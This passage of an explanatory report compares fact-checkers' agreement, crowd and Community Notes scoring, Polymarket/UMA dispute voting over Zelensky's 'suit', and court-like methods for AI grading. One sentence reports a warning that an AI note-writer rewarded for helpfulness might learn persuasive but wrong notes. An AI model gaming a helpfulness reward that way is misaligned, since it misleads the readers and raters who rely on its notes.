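Two later studies seem to give opposite answers. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared how PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker rated statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. Both outlets had checked only about one statement in ten. For these shared statements, an earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. The two outlets agreed fairly well on outright truths and falsehoods, but less in the middle of the scale.

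Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, used software to match similar claims in 22,349 articles from PolitiFact and Snopes, a site known for checking internet rumours. They found 749 Snopes claims with a match at PolitiFact, and 521 of them (69.6%) had the same rating on both sites. The researchers examined the other 228 by hand and concluded that only one was a real contradiction.

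| Why the ratings differed | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes used a finer set of labels, such as "scam" or "miscaptioned" | 98 |
| The outlets focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The two claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes said "unproven" and PolitiFact said "false" | 13 |
| Contradiction | 1 |

Snopes and PolitiFact contradicted each other because they interpreted one word differently. Ben Carson, a Republican politician, had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose his citizenship, and both sites checked whether he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes rated the claim "mostly true" because it took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants, while PolitiFact rated it "mostly false" because it thought the word could cover any American.

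Whether the outlets almost never conflict depends on what counts as a conflict. The 57 mismatched claims clearly shouldn't count, which leaves 692. The different labels probably shouldn't either. But the next-to-last row and the one about focus contain differences that matter to readers. For example, both outlets agreed that members of Congress had not received a 21% pay rise, but Snopes rated the claim "false" and PolitiFact rated it "mostly false" because the members' office budgets had grown. Counting these two rows and the contradiction gives 73 differences in 692 claims, or about one in ten.

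Lee and colleagues attribute the 13 "unproven" cases to timing. In one case, Snopes couldn't establish whether the rapper DMX had been vaccinated shortly before a heart attack, and three days later PolitiFact rated the rumour "false". PolitiFact's rule that the speaker has to prove the claim may also have contributed, since an outlet with that rule and no "unproven" label has little choice but to rate an unproven claim "false".

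The two studies also measured agreement differently. When Lee and colleagues merged "true" with "mostly true" and "false" with "mostly false", raw agreement was 74.2%. They didn't correct this for chance. Suppose each outlet had rated 70% of the shared claims false, 20% true and 10% in between. Chance agreement would be 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, and kappa would be

(0.742 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.44

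That is close to Lim's 0.52. Much of the apparent conflict therefore arises because Lee and colleagues explained the disagreements they found case by case, while Lim counted the ones she found.

The samples also differ, since candidates often choose vague words, whereas Snopes checks many invented rumours. We can't infer much from either result about the roughly nine claims in ten that only one outlet checked. Lee and colleagues manually reviewed only the claims whose ratings differed, so some of the 521 agreements may also pair different claims.

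### Can a crowd replace the professionals?

In 2021 Jennifer Allen, Antonio Arechar, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand compared how three professional fact-checkers and 1,128 Americans recruited online rated 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. The professionals researched each article, while the laypeople read only the headline and opening sentence. The ratings of small crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans correlated with the professionals' average rating about as strongly as the professionals' ratings correlated with each other (about 0.62).

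This is impressive for people who did no research, but the comparison slightly favours the crowd. An average of three professionals is a steadier target than one professional. If professionals correlate with each other at 0.62 and make independent errors, a fourth one would be expected to correlate with the average of the other three at

0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) = 0.72

So a crowd at 0.62 is good, but probably not quite as good as hiring another professional.

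Individual members of a crowd can be very unreliable. *The Magnitude of Truth* (Mizzaro, 2025) describes experiments in which online workers rated politicians' statements that fact-checkers had already rated. The workers used a search engine that hid the fact-checkers' own pages. Agreement between workers was very low, with an alpha between 0.07 and 0.13. But the average rating from ten workers separated true statements from false ones well once the researchers merged PolitiFact's six ratings into two or three. The averages were less accurate for statements in the middle of the scale and generally didn't distinguish neighbouring ratings.

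Averaging works this well because random errors cancel out. If two workers' ratings correlate at r, the average ratings of two separate panels of n workers correlate at

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the ratings of two individual workers correlate at r = 0.1, the average ratings of two panels of ten correlate at 0.53, and those of two panels of fifty at 0.85. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that most workers share, however large the panel, and members of the same party may share many mistakes about political claims. Allen and her colleagues dealt with this by balancing the crowd politically and assigning the articles. On a social network, people choose what to rate. When Allen, Martel and Rand studied Twitter's early crowd-checking programme in 2022, they found that users mostly challenged posts by their political opponents.

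### How Community Notes scores a note

That programme became Community Notes on X, as Twitter is now called. Volunteers write short notes that add context to a post, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A simple average would let the larger political camp decide, so the system instead tries to explain every rating with a formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

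The rater term is high for people who like most notes. The viewpoints are numbers that the software estimates from which people rate the same notes alike, without asking anyone about politics. If a rater's viewpoint and a note's viewpoint have the same sign, their product is positive and the formula predicts a higher rating. The note term is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for the rater term and the viewpoints, and it determines whether X shows the note. In the basic published version, a note needs a term of at least 0.40 to be shown.

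For example, suppose the overall mean is 0.5, the rater terms are all 0, and there are two camps with viewpoints −1 and +1. The formula can then fit three notes exactly:

| Note | Camp −1 | Camp +1 | Note term | Note viewpoint | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | No |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | No |

For note B, the formula predicts 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for the first camp and 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for the second. The sizes of the camps don't affect the note term here. If 90 of 100 raters belonged to the first camp, note B's average rating would be 0.90, but its note term would still be 0. The real system estimates all the terms together from incomplete ratings and pulls them towards zero, so a note with few ratings rarely passes.

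The note term measures helpfulness across viewpoints, not truth, so a false note could pass if both camps believed it. For example, a note that gave the 51% divorce ratio as a couple's chance of divorcing might do well, since neither camp has much reason to object. An accurate note about a stolen election or a vaccine could fail because one camp rejects it.

The second failure appears to be more common. In a 2024 JAMA study, researchers rated 97.5% of a sample of notes about Covid-19 vaccines entirely accurate. The same year, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the American election and reported that 74% had accurate notes that X wasn't showing to all users. The samples covered different topics, but together they suggest that the system is cautious, often showing no note, and that the notes it does show are usually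 accurate.

A missing note is hard to interpret because the post may be true, may have attracted no raters, or may have divided them. Notes can also come too late. Saju and colleagues cite research finding that false information can get 95% of its views within 24 hours.

For ambiguous claims, though, a note has an advantage over a rating because its writers don't have to choose a label. A note on Rubio's claim could say that conservatives are the largest group, but a majority only when pollsters leave out "moderate". People from both parties might accept that sentence even if they would never agree on "half true".

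### Meta, AI notes and chatbots

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and have users write notes instead. Meta started with X's published method for scoring notes. Previously, PolitiFact and other organisations rated posts, and Facebook decided what to do about those posts. American fact-checkers therefore lost a customer and much of their influence over what people see, but they could still publish, and PolitiFact was still checking politicians' statements in August 2026.

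In July 2025, X began letting AI systems write Community Notes too, though people still rate them. This could produce notes much faster and cover posts that volunteers skip. Haiwen Li and colleagues, who proposed the design, warned that a program rewarded for helpfulness might learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. The scoring rule doesn't filter out falsehoods that appeal to both camps, and a program can try far more wordings than a volunteer can. Some of the ratings should probably come from people who check the sources first.

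Users can also skip the notes and ask a chatbot. Saju and colleagues describe an early test in which ChatGPT gave the right verdict on 72% of 12,784 statements PolitiFact had checked, and did better on true statements than false ones. In their own tests, models made more mistakes on claims worded as facts than on claims worded as opinions. All of these models are now old, and the judge in NewsBench, which can use search, is a better guide to current systems.

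Newer models will score higher on such tests, but part of the gain may come from looking up PolitiFact's ratings on the web. Mizzaro's group hid those pages from its workers to keep them from doing the same. Looking up a rating is fine for someone who only wants to know what PolitiFact decided, but a developer who wants to know whether a chatbot can check new claims has to test it on claims that nobody has rated yet.

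The ratings used as gold labels can also change. A chatbot that called Rubio's claim "half true" would have been marked wrong on 20 February 2012 but right four days later.

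## How are bets settled when the wording of a claim is disputed?

In a prediction market, people bet on whether a written claim will come true, so a dispute about the wording immediately costs someone money. They trade "yes" and "no" shares. Each winning share pays $1, which comes from the losers, and each losing share pays nothing. A "yes" price of 30 cents therefore means traders put the chance at roughly 30%.

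Disputes are rare but can involve large sums. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, counted 558 disputed markets among 140,582 on Polymarket, one of the largest exchanges, in October 2025. Trades in the disputed markets totaled about $972 million.

### What the rules say

Polymarket publishes rules for each market and warns traders that the rules, not the title, determine who wins. In one notorious market, traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. Struct's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?*, a record of the trading, gives the rules in full.

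| Part | The suit market |
|---|---|
| Question | Does a photograph or video show Zelensky "wearing a suit"? |
| Deadline | 22 May to 30 June 2025, for both taking and releasing the images |
| Source | "A consensus of credible reporting" |
| Unclear cases | Edited or AI-made images don't count, and anything short of "yes" is "no" |

The default of "no" works like a burden of proof on the "yes" side. But the rules never define "suit".

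If something unforeseen happens, Polymarket can publish "additional context", which is not allowed to change the question's basic intent. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of market designs, that such a note can still alter a bet people have already made, and that traders who miss it are at a disadvantage.

### From a proposed answer to a vote

Polymarket gets most of its answers through UMA, a system in which people who own a digital token, also called UMA, vote on disputed facts. The procedure has up to five steps:

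1. Someone proposes an answer and deposits a bond, typically $750. They lose it if the answer is wrong or too early.
2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the answer by depositing the same amount. If nobody does, the answer stands.
3. After a challenge, someone proposes an answer again, and a second two-hour window opens.
4. After a second challenge, people post evidence and argue online for a day or two.
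5. Token holders vote for about two days. They can choose "yes", "no", "too early" or "unknown".

Under the rules in UMA's *FAQs*, a successful challenger receives half of the proposer's bond. Someone who risks $750 to win $375 should challenge only if they are at least two-thirds sure of winning. But a trader who would also gain $50,000 from a different answer should challenge even with a 2% chance of winning.

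Most votes aren't about wording. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) classified 3,323 past UMA votes and found that 54% ended in "too early", 25% in "yes", 19% in "no" and 2% in "unknown". They treat the "too early" cases as harmless timing mistakes. That is probably right for most, but two of the three votes on the suit market ended in "too early", so the category includes some disputes about meaning.

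A program settles bets on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise, without a vote. It compares two average prices from a data feed, and a tie counts as "up" under the rules.

### What a voter gains by joining the majority

To vote, people must stake their tokens, which means locking them up. UMA's *DVM 2.0*, a description of the voting system, sets the penalty for a wrong or missed vote at 0.1% of a voter's stake. UMA divides these penalties among the voters who chose the winning answer. If w is the share of all staked tokens that backed that answer, then

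gain per token for a winning vote = 0.001 × (1 − w) / w

loss per token for any other vote = 0.001

Suppose a voter has staked 10,000 tokens and expects 80% of all staked tokens to back whichever answer wins. She then gains 2.5 tokens if she votes with the majority and loses 10 if she votes against it. She is sure that Zelensky wore a suit, but thinks there is a 90% chance that the majority will say "no".

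| Her vote | If "yes" wins | If "no" wins | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | +2.5 | −10 | 0.1 × 2.5 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.75 |
| "No" | −10 | +2.5 | 0.9 × 2.5 − 0.1 × 10 = +1.25 |

A voter who expects the majority to disagree with her does better by voting against her own belief. What Zelensky wore affects her payoff only by influencing how the others vote. UMA explains that voters "are incentivized to vote with the majority".

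This draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that people who can't communicate often converge on the most obvious answer. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* argues that voters who don't collude are most likely to agree on the truth. Votes therefore stay secret until everyone has cast them. This should work well for the score of a football match. But when the wording is unclear, the most obvious answer may be whatever voters decided last time, and voters can still read each other's arguments in the public chat.

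The penalty is small enough that a conscientious voter can afford to dissent, but so can a dishonest one with money on the result.

### Did Zelensky wear a suit?

The bet grew out of a White House meeting in February 2025, where a reporter asked Zelensky why he wasn't wearing a suit. He said he would wear a *kostyum* when the war was over, so a bet on a suit was partly a bet on peace. "Yes" cost about 6 cents when Polymarket opened its first suit market in April. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* notes that the Ukrainian word *kostyum* can also mean a uniform or a matching outfit.

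On 28 May, Zelensky wore a black jacket and trousers in Berlin. Few journalists wrote about the outfit, and UMA's voters decided it wasn't a suit. On 24 June, he wore the same outfit to a NATO summit. This time the BBC reported that he had swapped his fatigues for a "black suit", as Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* recounts.

According to DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*, the "yes" side argued that the rules based the outcome on media reports, and that most outlets covering the event had called the outfit a suit. The "no" side replied that the jacket was more stylised than a normal suit jacket, that he wore no tie, and that voters had already rejected a similar outfit.

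The two sides disagreed partly because they read "a consensus of credible reporting" differently. It could mean that journalists establish what Zelensky wore, or that they also decide whether to call it a suit. The "yes" side had the better case on the second reading, though Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark describe the media as equivocal. The earlier ruling was a good precedent if the question was about clothes, but a weak one if it was about reporting, because there had been so little reporting in May.

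The market went to a vote three times, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*.

| Dispute | "Too early" (no suit yet) | "Yes" | "No" | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 92.74% | 7.26% | – | – |
| 30 June | 93.76% | 6.00% | 0.24% | – |
| 4 July | 1.30% | 5.44% | 93.25% | 0.02% |

The market settled as "no" on 8 July. Votes were counted by token, not by person, and every voter knew from the earlier ruling which answer was likely to win. These majorities therefore don't show that 93% of people thought the outfit wasn't a suit.

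The traders seem to have understood this. DL News put the volume at just over $14 million early in the dispute, and by the end it was $242 million (Struct's figure is $275 million). So most of the trading came after the photographs, when people were betting on how the voters would decide rather than on what Zelensky wore. "Yes" never rose above 20 cents in the final days. That low price was a good forecast of the verdict, but it did not measure the probability that he had worn a suit.

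One user called the result "the biggest scam in Polymarket history" and accused large token holders of manipulating it, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, had told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion. He said token holders have a strong reason to be fair because manipulation would make their tokens worthless.

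### When a few people hold many votes

An earlier case drew a more serious accusation because the facts seemed clear. It involved a March 2025 market, with about $7 million in trades, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. According to Liu and colleagues, no qualifying deal existed when someone proposed resolving it as "yes". Others challenged the proposal, but the vote confirmed it. Liu and colleagues cite a report in The Block that Polymarket blamed an "unprecedented" attack by a single large token holder.

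An answer needs the support of 65% of all staked tokens, so someone with 30% can't impose one alone. But if other voters learn how that person will vote, they have a reason to vote the same way, since they profit from being in the majority. Holders of just over 35% can also block any answer, which sends the question to another round.

The possible gains far exceed the penalty. Suppose an attacker buys a million "yes" shares at 2 cents each, when "yes" is plainly false, and then swings the vote to "yes". The profit is $980,000. A 0.1% penalty would cancel that profit only if the attacker had staked $980 million.

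UMA's *Known Issues*, written for an older version of the system, describes a similar problem with bribery. If honest voters earn 2 cents for each dollar of tokens, each voter gains by taking a slightly larger bribe, whatever the others do. They would all lose if a majority took the bribe and the token collapsed, but one small holder can't prevent that. UMA's answer was that token holders could vote to raise the reward for honest voting above any bribe.

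Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who thinks a vote was wrong pay to send it to a trusted reviewer, who could take the stakes of those who voted wrongly. Voters' possible losses would have to be at least as large as the gain from cheating. The scheme excludes ambiguous markets, because punishing wrong answers makes no sense when a question has no single right answer.

### Staff decisions and annulment

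Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange, has its own staff settle bets. They check each outcome against the source named in the rules, and a review committee handles ambiguous cases (Kota, 2026, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*). The staff aren't paid to guess how token holders will vote. Traders know who is responsible for a decision, but they have to trust one company's judgement.

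Metaculus, a forecasting site where people mostly compete for accuracy scores, can also decline to give an answer. It closes a question as "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the question is faulty. The forecasts don't count in either case. A single label such as "not enough evidence" would not distinguish the two cases.

Annulling a bet is harder once shares have been resold. Suppose Bob paid 20 cents for a "yes" share and Carol later paid 95 cents for a "no" share. Refunding both would cost $1.15, but the exchange holds only $1 for each pair of shares, and the rest went to earlier owners who sold at a profit. The exchange could pay 50 cents on every share, which is roughly what happens under UMA's "unknown" verdict. That isn't neutral, because Bob would gain 30 cents and Carol would lose 45.

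UMA's payoffs also discourage voters from choosing "unknown." A voter who thought the suit question had no right answer would have lost tokens by saying so, unless most others did too. The 0.02% for "unknown" is therefore weak evidence of how many voters found the wording unclear. Asking voters separately for the best answer and whether reasonable readers would disagree might give better evidence, as long as pay for the second answer didn't depend on matching the majority.

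### Can AI settle the bets?

Kota tested three small or older language models on 1,189 Kalshi questions that the exchange had already settled, using the same search results for each model. A vote weighted by the models' confidence matched Kalshi's answer 83.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the best single model. The gain was small because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Letting them debate lowered accuracy to about 76%, because some models abandoned correct answers in response to more confident models.

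The models were much more useful for sorting easy questions from hard ones. All three agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and on those they were right 97.9% of the time. The published figures imply that they were right about 71% of the time on the rest. As Kota suggests, an exchange could settle the high-confidence questions automatically and send the others to people.

Disputed markets are a harder test. Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 of them, letting the models search the web but only for information from before UMA's decision. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched UMA's verdict 89.6% of the time. But this score measures agreement with UMA's voters, so a model that called the outfit a suit would have been marked wrong.

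Given only the rules, the best model was right 57% of the time about whether a market would end in a dispute, when guessing would give 50%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from events rather than wording. It seems more likely that a dispute needs both unclear wording and an event that exposes it, since the word "suit" caused no dispute until Zelensky wore a jacket that only some people considered a suit.

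### What better wording can fix

Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark collected wording problems from real markets. Many have a simple remedy.

| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline cases | Does finding debris count as finding a missing submersible? | Say what counts |
| Two winners | A Super Bowl coach got two showers of Gatorade, in different colours | Say "first", or set a payout for ties |
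| Hidden assumption | A bet on a divorce, when nobody knew whether the couple had married | Cover the case where they hadn't |
| No neutral source | The US and Iran disagreed about whether a strike had destroyed a nuclear site | Add an "unverified" outcome |

Polymarket learned from the suit dispute when it wrote the rules for a later market on whether Zelensky would wear a suit and tie at his next meeting with Donald Trump. The rules, reproduced in Orrery's *Zelenskyy wears a suit and tie during next Trump meeting?*, require a jacket, trousers, dress shirt and necktie, and include a photograph of his earlier outfit as an example of what doesn't count. They also define when a meeting ends. These rules would have settled the 2025 dispute, though traders might still have disagreed about whether a jacket and trousers that didn't match counted as a suit.

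Exchanges don't always apply the lessons of earlier markets to new ones. The original suit market required images to be both taken and released before the deadline. In 2026, traders sued Polymarket over a market on whether the company Strategy had sold Bitcoin, because the sale came before the deadline and the announcement came after it. Courts interpret an unclear contract clause against the party that wrote it, but that rule would be little help here because the losses fall on other traders, not on Polymarket, which publishes the rules.

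Some words are hard to define in any market. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that a market on peace with Iran stalled in June 2026 because an interim agreement might not satisfy the word "permanent". Nobody can observe by a deadline that a peace is permanent, so the rules would have to say which terms in an agreement are enough to count. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that traders also disagreed about whether Polymarket's American exchange was "live" when only a small group of testers could use it.

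Naming a source in the rules removes some of this doubt. In a market on whether Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified inventor, has moved any coins, the rules rely on the wallets that the data firm Arkham labels as Satoshi's, so traders don't have to agree on who Satoshi is. Challengers still disputed two proposals to settle the market as "yes", and it was in final review on 6 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*.

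Longer rules also have a drawback, because they can make a market's outcome depend on details its title doesn't mention. A trader who sees only "Will Zelensky wear a suit?" may not expect the answer to depend on a necktie, and people who study the full rules can profit from those who don't.

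## Which court methods have been tried in automated scoring, and how well did they work?

Since 2021, researchers have proposed or built automated versions of several legal methods, including a negligence standard, rules of interpretation, appeals, panels and precedent. Some made verdicts more accurate or more consistent, though in one test asking a model five times did as well.

### A negligence standard

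Evans and colleagues proposed institutions that would judge AI systems' statements when someone challenged them. Penalising every false statement would be unfair, because no system can know everything. They therefore suggested penalising "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such. If a chatbot says a bridge is open one minute after an accident closes it, the statement is false but not negligent. It would be negligent if the bridge had been closed for a month and the closure was listed on the council's website.

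The standard ignores how capable the particular chatbot is, because otherwise companies could escape blame by releasing weak systems. English negligence law similarly holds a learner driver to the standard of a competent one. In one version, investigators with all the evidence give a statement an accuracy score from 0 to 1, and a group of comparison AI systems scores it too. The statement is negligent if both scores fall below a threshold, such as 0.3. If the investigators give it 0.1 but the comparison systems give it 0.8, it is an excusable mistake.

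This standard would rise as the comparison systems improved, but it would excuse any mistake they all shared. It also measures blame rather than truth. Someone who drives to the closed bridge is stuck whether or not the error was negligent, so a grader would need to report negligence separately from truth.

To save money, Evans and colleagues would start with cheap software that predicts what a full investigation would conclude. A claim would get a more thorough check if the prediction was uncertain or if someone paid for the check. Full investigations would be rare enough that expert panels or juries would be affordable. Kota's test on Kalshi's betting questions offers some support for this approach, because his models were nearly always right when they confidently agreed.

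In a simple average, one clear lie with an accuracy of 0 counts the same as four half-truths with an accuracy of 0.75. The severity penalty that Evans and colleagues suggest, (1 − accuracy)ᵃ, changes that. With a = 4:

one lie: (1 − 0)⁴ = 1

four half-truths: 4 × (1 − 0.75)⁴ = 4 × 0.0039 = 0.016

The lie now counts 64 times as much as the four half-truths together. But a high value of a makes the total depend almost entirely on the claims the grader rejects most firmly. Automated graders seem to make more mistakes when they reject claims than when they accept them, so a few wrong rejections could ruin an honest system's score.

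Evans and colleagues worry most about who would control such an institution. A government or company that controlled it could use it for censorship or propaganda. Even an honest institution could entrench today's mistakes if AI systems stopped repeating a claim it had wrongly judged false. Evans and colleagues therefore recommend that the institution not rely strongly on precedent, that it treat many verdicts as provisional, and that AI systems remain free to express unpopular views if they make their uncertainty clear.

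### Rules of interpretation

Judges use traditional guidelines, called canons, to interpret unclear laws. Under one canon, a law that lists some things excludes those it doesn't list. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested whether canons make language models more consistent. The models judged whether chatbots' answers complied with rules such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment", so the study concerns compliance rather than truth.

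They measured disagreement with entropy. If a share p of the judges say that an answer complies, then

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With five judges, entropy is 0 if they all agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

The researchers adapted 56 rules from principles Anthropic had published for its Claude models. Without a canon, five open models disagreed about more than half of the answers on 20 of the rules. The researchers then had the models judge 5,000 real conversations against the five most divisive rules, first without a canon and then with each of 12 canons in the prompt.

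| The answer must… | No canon | Best canon | Worst canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| avoid unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Average entropy across the five rules was 0.67 without a canon and between 0.52 and 0.61 with one. The most effective canon told the models to assume that every word in a rule adds something to its meaning, but no canon was best for every rule. Telling the models to follow a rule's literal words or its broader purpose often reversed their judgements, so a developer's choice of canon may also determine the verdict.

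The canons may not account for all of the improvement, because the prompts that contained a canon also included a warning that many rules are ambiguous and that judges must resolve the ambiguity. The prompt without a canon didn't include this warning. Entropy on the rule about assumptions fell from 0.59 to 0.46 with the canon that specific instructions override general ones, even though that rule is a single instruction with nothing to override. A fairer comparison would keep the warning and remove only the canon.

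He and colleagues also tried rewriting rules, as a legislature might amend an unclear law. They trained a small model to produce new wording. Its reward was weighted 80% on agreement and 20% on staying close to the original text. They measured agreement by having a single larger model judge each answer once under each of 12 canons.

| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
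|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, family and property rights | Don't infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
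| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These reductions are much larger than those from canons, but partly because the first three rewrites require less. A soup recipe neither promotes nor opposes torture, so it clearly passes only the new rule. Most of the seven people who compared the versions thought these rewrites mostly kept the original meaning. They were less happy with a second method, which prompted a model for clearer wording without rewarding it for staying close to the original. This method turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement for a "song or rhyme" that promotes good behaviour.

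A developer could rewrite a fact-checking guideline in the same way, for example by replacing "most states" with "more than half of all states". Clearer guidelines have already helped human fact-checkers agree. The song shows why someone should compare the old and new versions before using the new one.

### Appeals against the answer key

*DeepFact* describes a test whose gold labels can change on appeal. If a grader disagrees with a label, it submits its evidence and reasoning. An auditor compares them with the reasons for the existing label and changes the label if the grader's case is stronger. The researchers then score the grader against the updated labels.

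Researchers tested this by having PhD students check AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers had hidden 143 claims with known correct labels in the reports, including 120 with a planted error. Without the graders' help, the students labelled only 60.8% of these claims correctly. Someone who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84%, so the students must have missed many of the planted errors.

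The experts then audited challenges from three increasingly strong AI graders, one per round. The experts' accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The three rounds took about a third of their total time, because the number of disputes fell each round.

The published percentages imply these counts for the first round:

| Before the audit | Claims | Expert right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and grader both right | 64 | 64 |
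| Only the grader right | 40 | 32 |
| Only the expert right | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts started with 87 correct answers and finished with 115, more than the grader's initial 104. They could usually tell good arguments from bad ones, though the grader's arguments led them to drop four correct answers. Rechecking alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since they corrected none of the 16 claims that the grader also had wrong. Those 16 also show the main limit of appeals, which is that nobody challenges a mistake both sides share.

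Over many rounds, the labels could drift towards whatever the graders find persuasive. DeepFact-Eval, the grader that made the challenges in the last two rounds, also came first on the finished test, with 83.4% against 69.1% for the best rival running on the same model. Some of that lead may come from its influence on the answer key. To limit drift, the researchers plan to keep testing the auditors on hidden claims and to have experts recheck the labels whenever more than 5% have changed. They also tried requiring a second, automated auditor to approve each change, which raised accuracy slightly in the second round but lowered it slightly in the third.

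### Panels, advocates and the option not to decide

A panel of models helps only if its members make different mistakes. *JuryProbe* (2026) cites research by Kohli showing that a large panel can provide far fewer independent votes than it has members. A standard approximation for n judges whose errors correlate at r is

independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent judges. *JuryProbe* describes a way to find claims that a panel is likely to accept by mistake and send them to a grader that checks the evidence.

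*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared a court-like "Tribunal" with simpler methods on 300 claims, giving every method the same evidence. In the Tribunal, one model quotes passages that bear on the claim and another looks for counter-evidence. Software checks that the quotations are real. A third model, the auditor, judges what each passage shows without knowing which model quoted it or what it was supposed to prove. Software works out the verdict from the remaining passages, or leaves the claim undetermined if there are none.

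| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One small model | 186 |
| A model from the same family, three times the size | 156 |
| The small model asked five times, majority verdict | 196 |
| The Tribunal alone | 153 to 164 |
| The small model, overruled whenever the Tribunal reached a verdict | 195 |

The Tribunal improved the small model's results by three percentage points, but so did asking the same model five times, at a similar cost. The Tribunal did worse when used alone because it left almost half of the claims undetermined. When it did reach a verdict, it was right 77% to 81% of the time. The larger model also gave no verdict much more often than the small one. These totals therefore favour methods that guess, and a newspaper that would rather publish no verdict than a wrong one might rank the methods differently.

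Pavlíček and colleagues removed all the relevant evidence to check whether the methods abstained when they should. Both the single models and the Tribunal still gave verdicts on 7% to 14% of claims, perhaps because the models had memorized some of the answers. An "undetermined" label is therefore useful but not fully reliable, and a single model can use it without a Tribunal.

It is harder to tell whether written reasons help, because few tests compare the same grader with and without them. *ClaimDB* (2026) describes a panel of three models from different companies that had to justify their verdicts. The panel caught all four faulty items in a sample of 150, but a panel that catches only half of all faulty items would still catch all four one time in 16. Reasons can also do harm, and Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse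 than people who saw none. Reasons seem most useful when someone checks them, as the auditors did in *DeepFact*.

### Precedent

Showing a model similar past cases could make its verdicts more consistent. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 65 borderline requests, such as refunds and insurance claims. Each request was shown to a model alongside three past cases with nearly the same facts. Changing only the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 42 percentage points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 33 points for GPT-5.6 Luna.

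In one case, a customer requested a refund for a game after playing it for three hours, but the policy guaranteed refunds only for games played for less than two hours. DeepSeek approved the request in all six attempts when the past decisions were approvals, and in none of six when they were denials.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When DeepSeek was shown past cases without their decisions, it approved new requests 26 percentage points less often if those cases were strong than if they were weak, perhaps because the new request looked worse by comparison. This happened about equally often whether or not human reviewers thought the request deserved approval, so the effect wasn't simply a correction of mistakes.

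A fact-checker with a file of past verdicts could face the same problem, although this study didn't test the grading of factual claims. One wrong verdict in the file could spread to similar borderline claims. In one of the study's experiments, the effect was 43 points when the past cases closely matched the request, but only 9 points when they resembled a different request.

Good precedents can still help. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Chen and Zhang in which past decisions guided new ones better than general rules did in most of the online communities tested. *CyberJurors* (2026) describes a system that turns the verdicts and reasons of 17 human jurors in online shopping disputes into guidelines for later cases. Storing reasons as well as outcomes should make it easier to tell when a past case doesn't apply.

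### How far does the comparison with courts hold?

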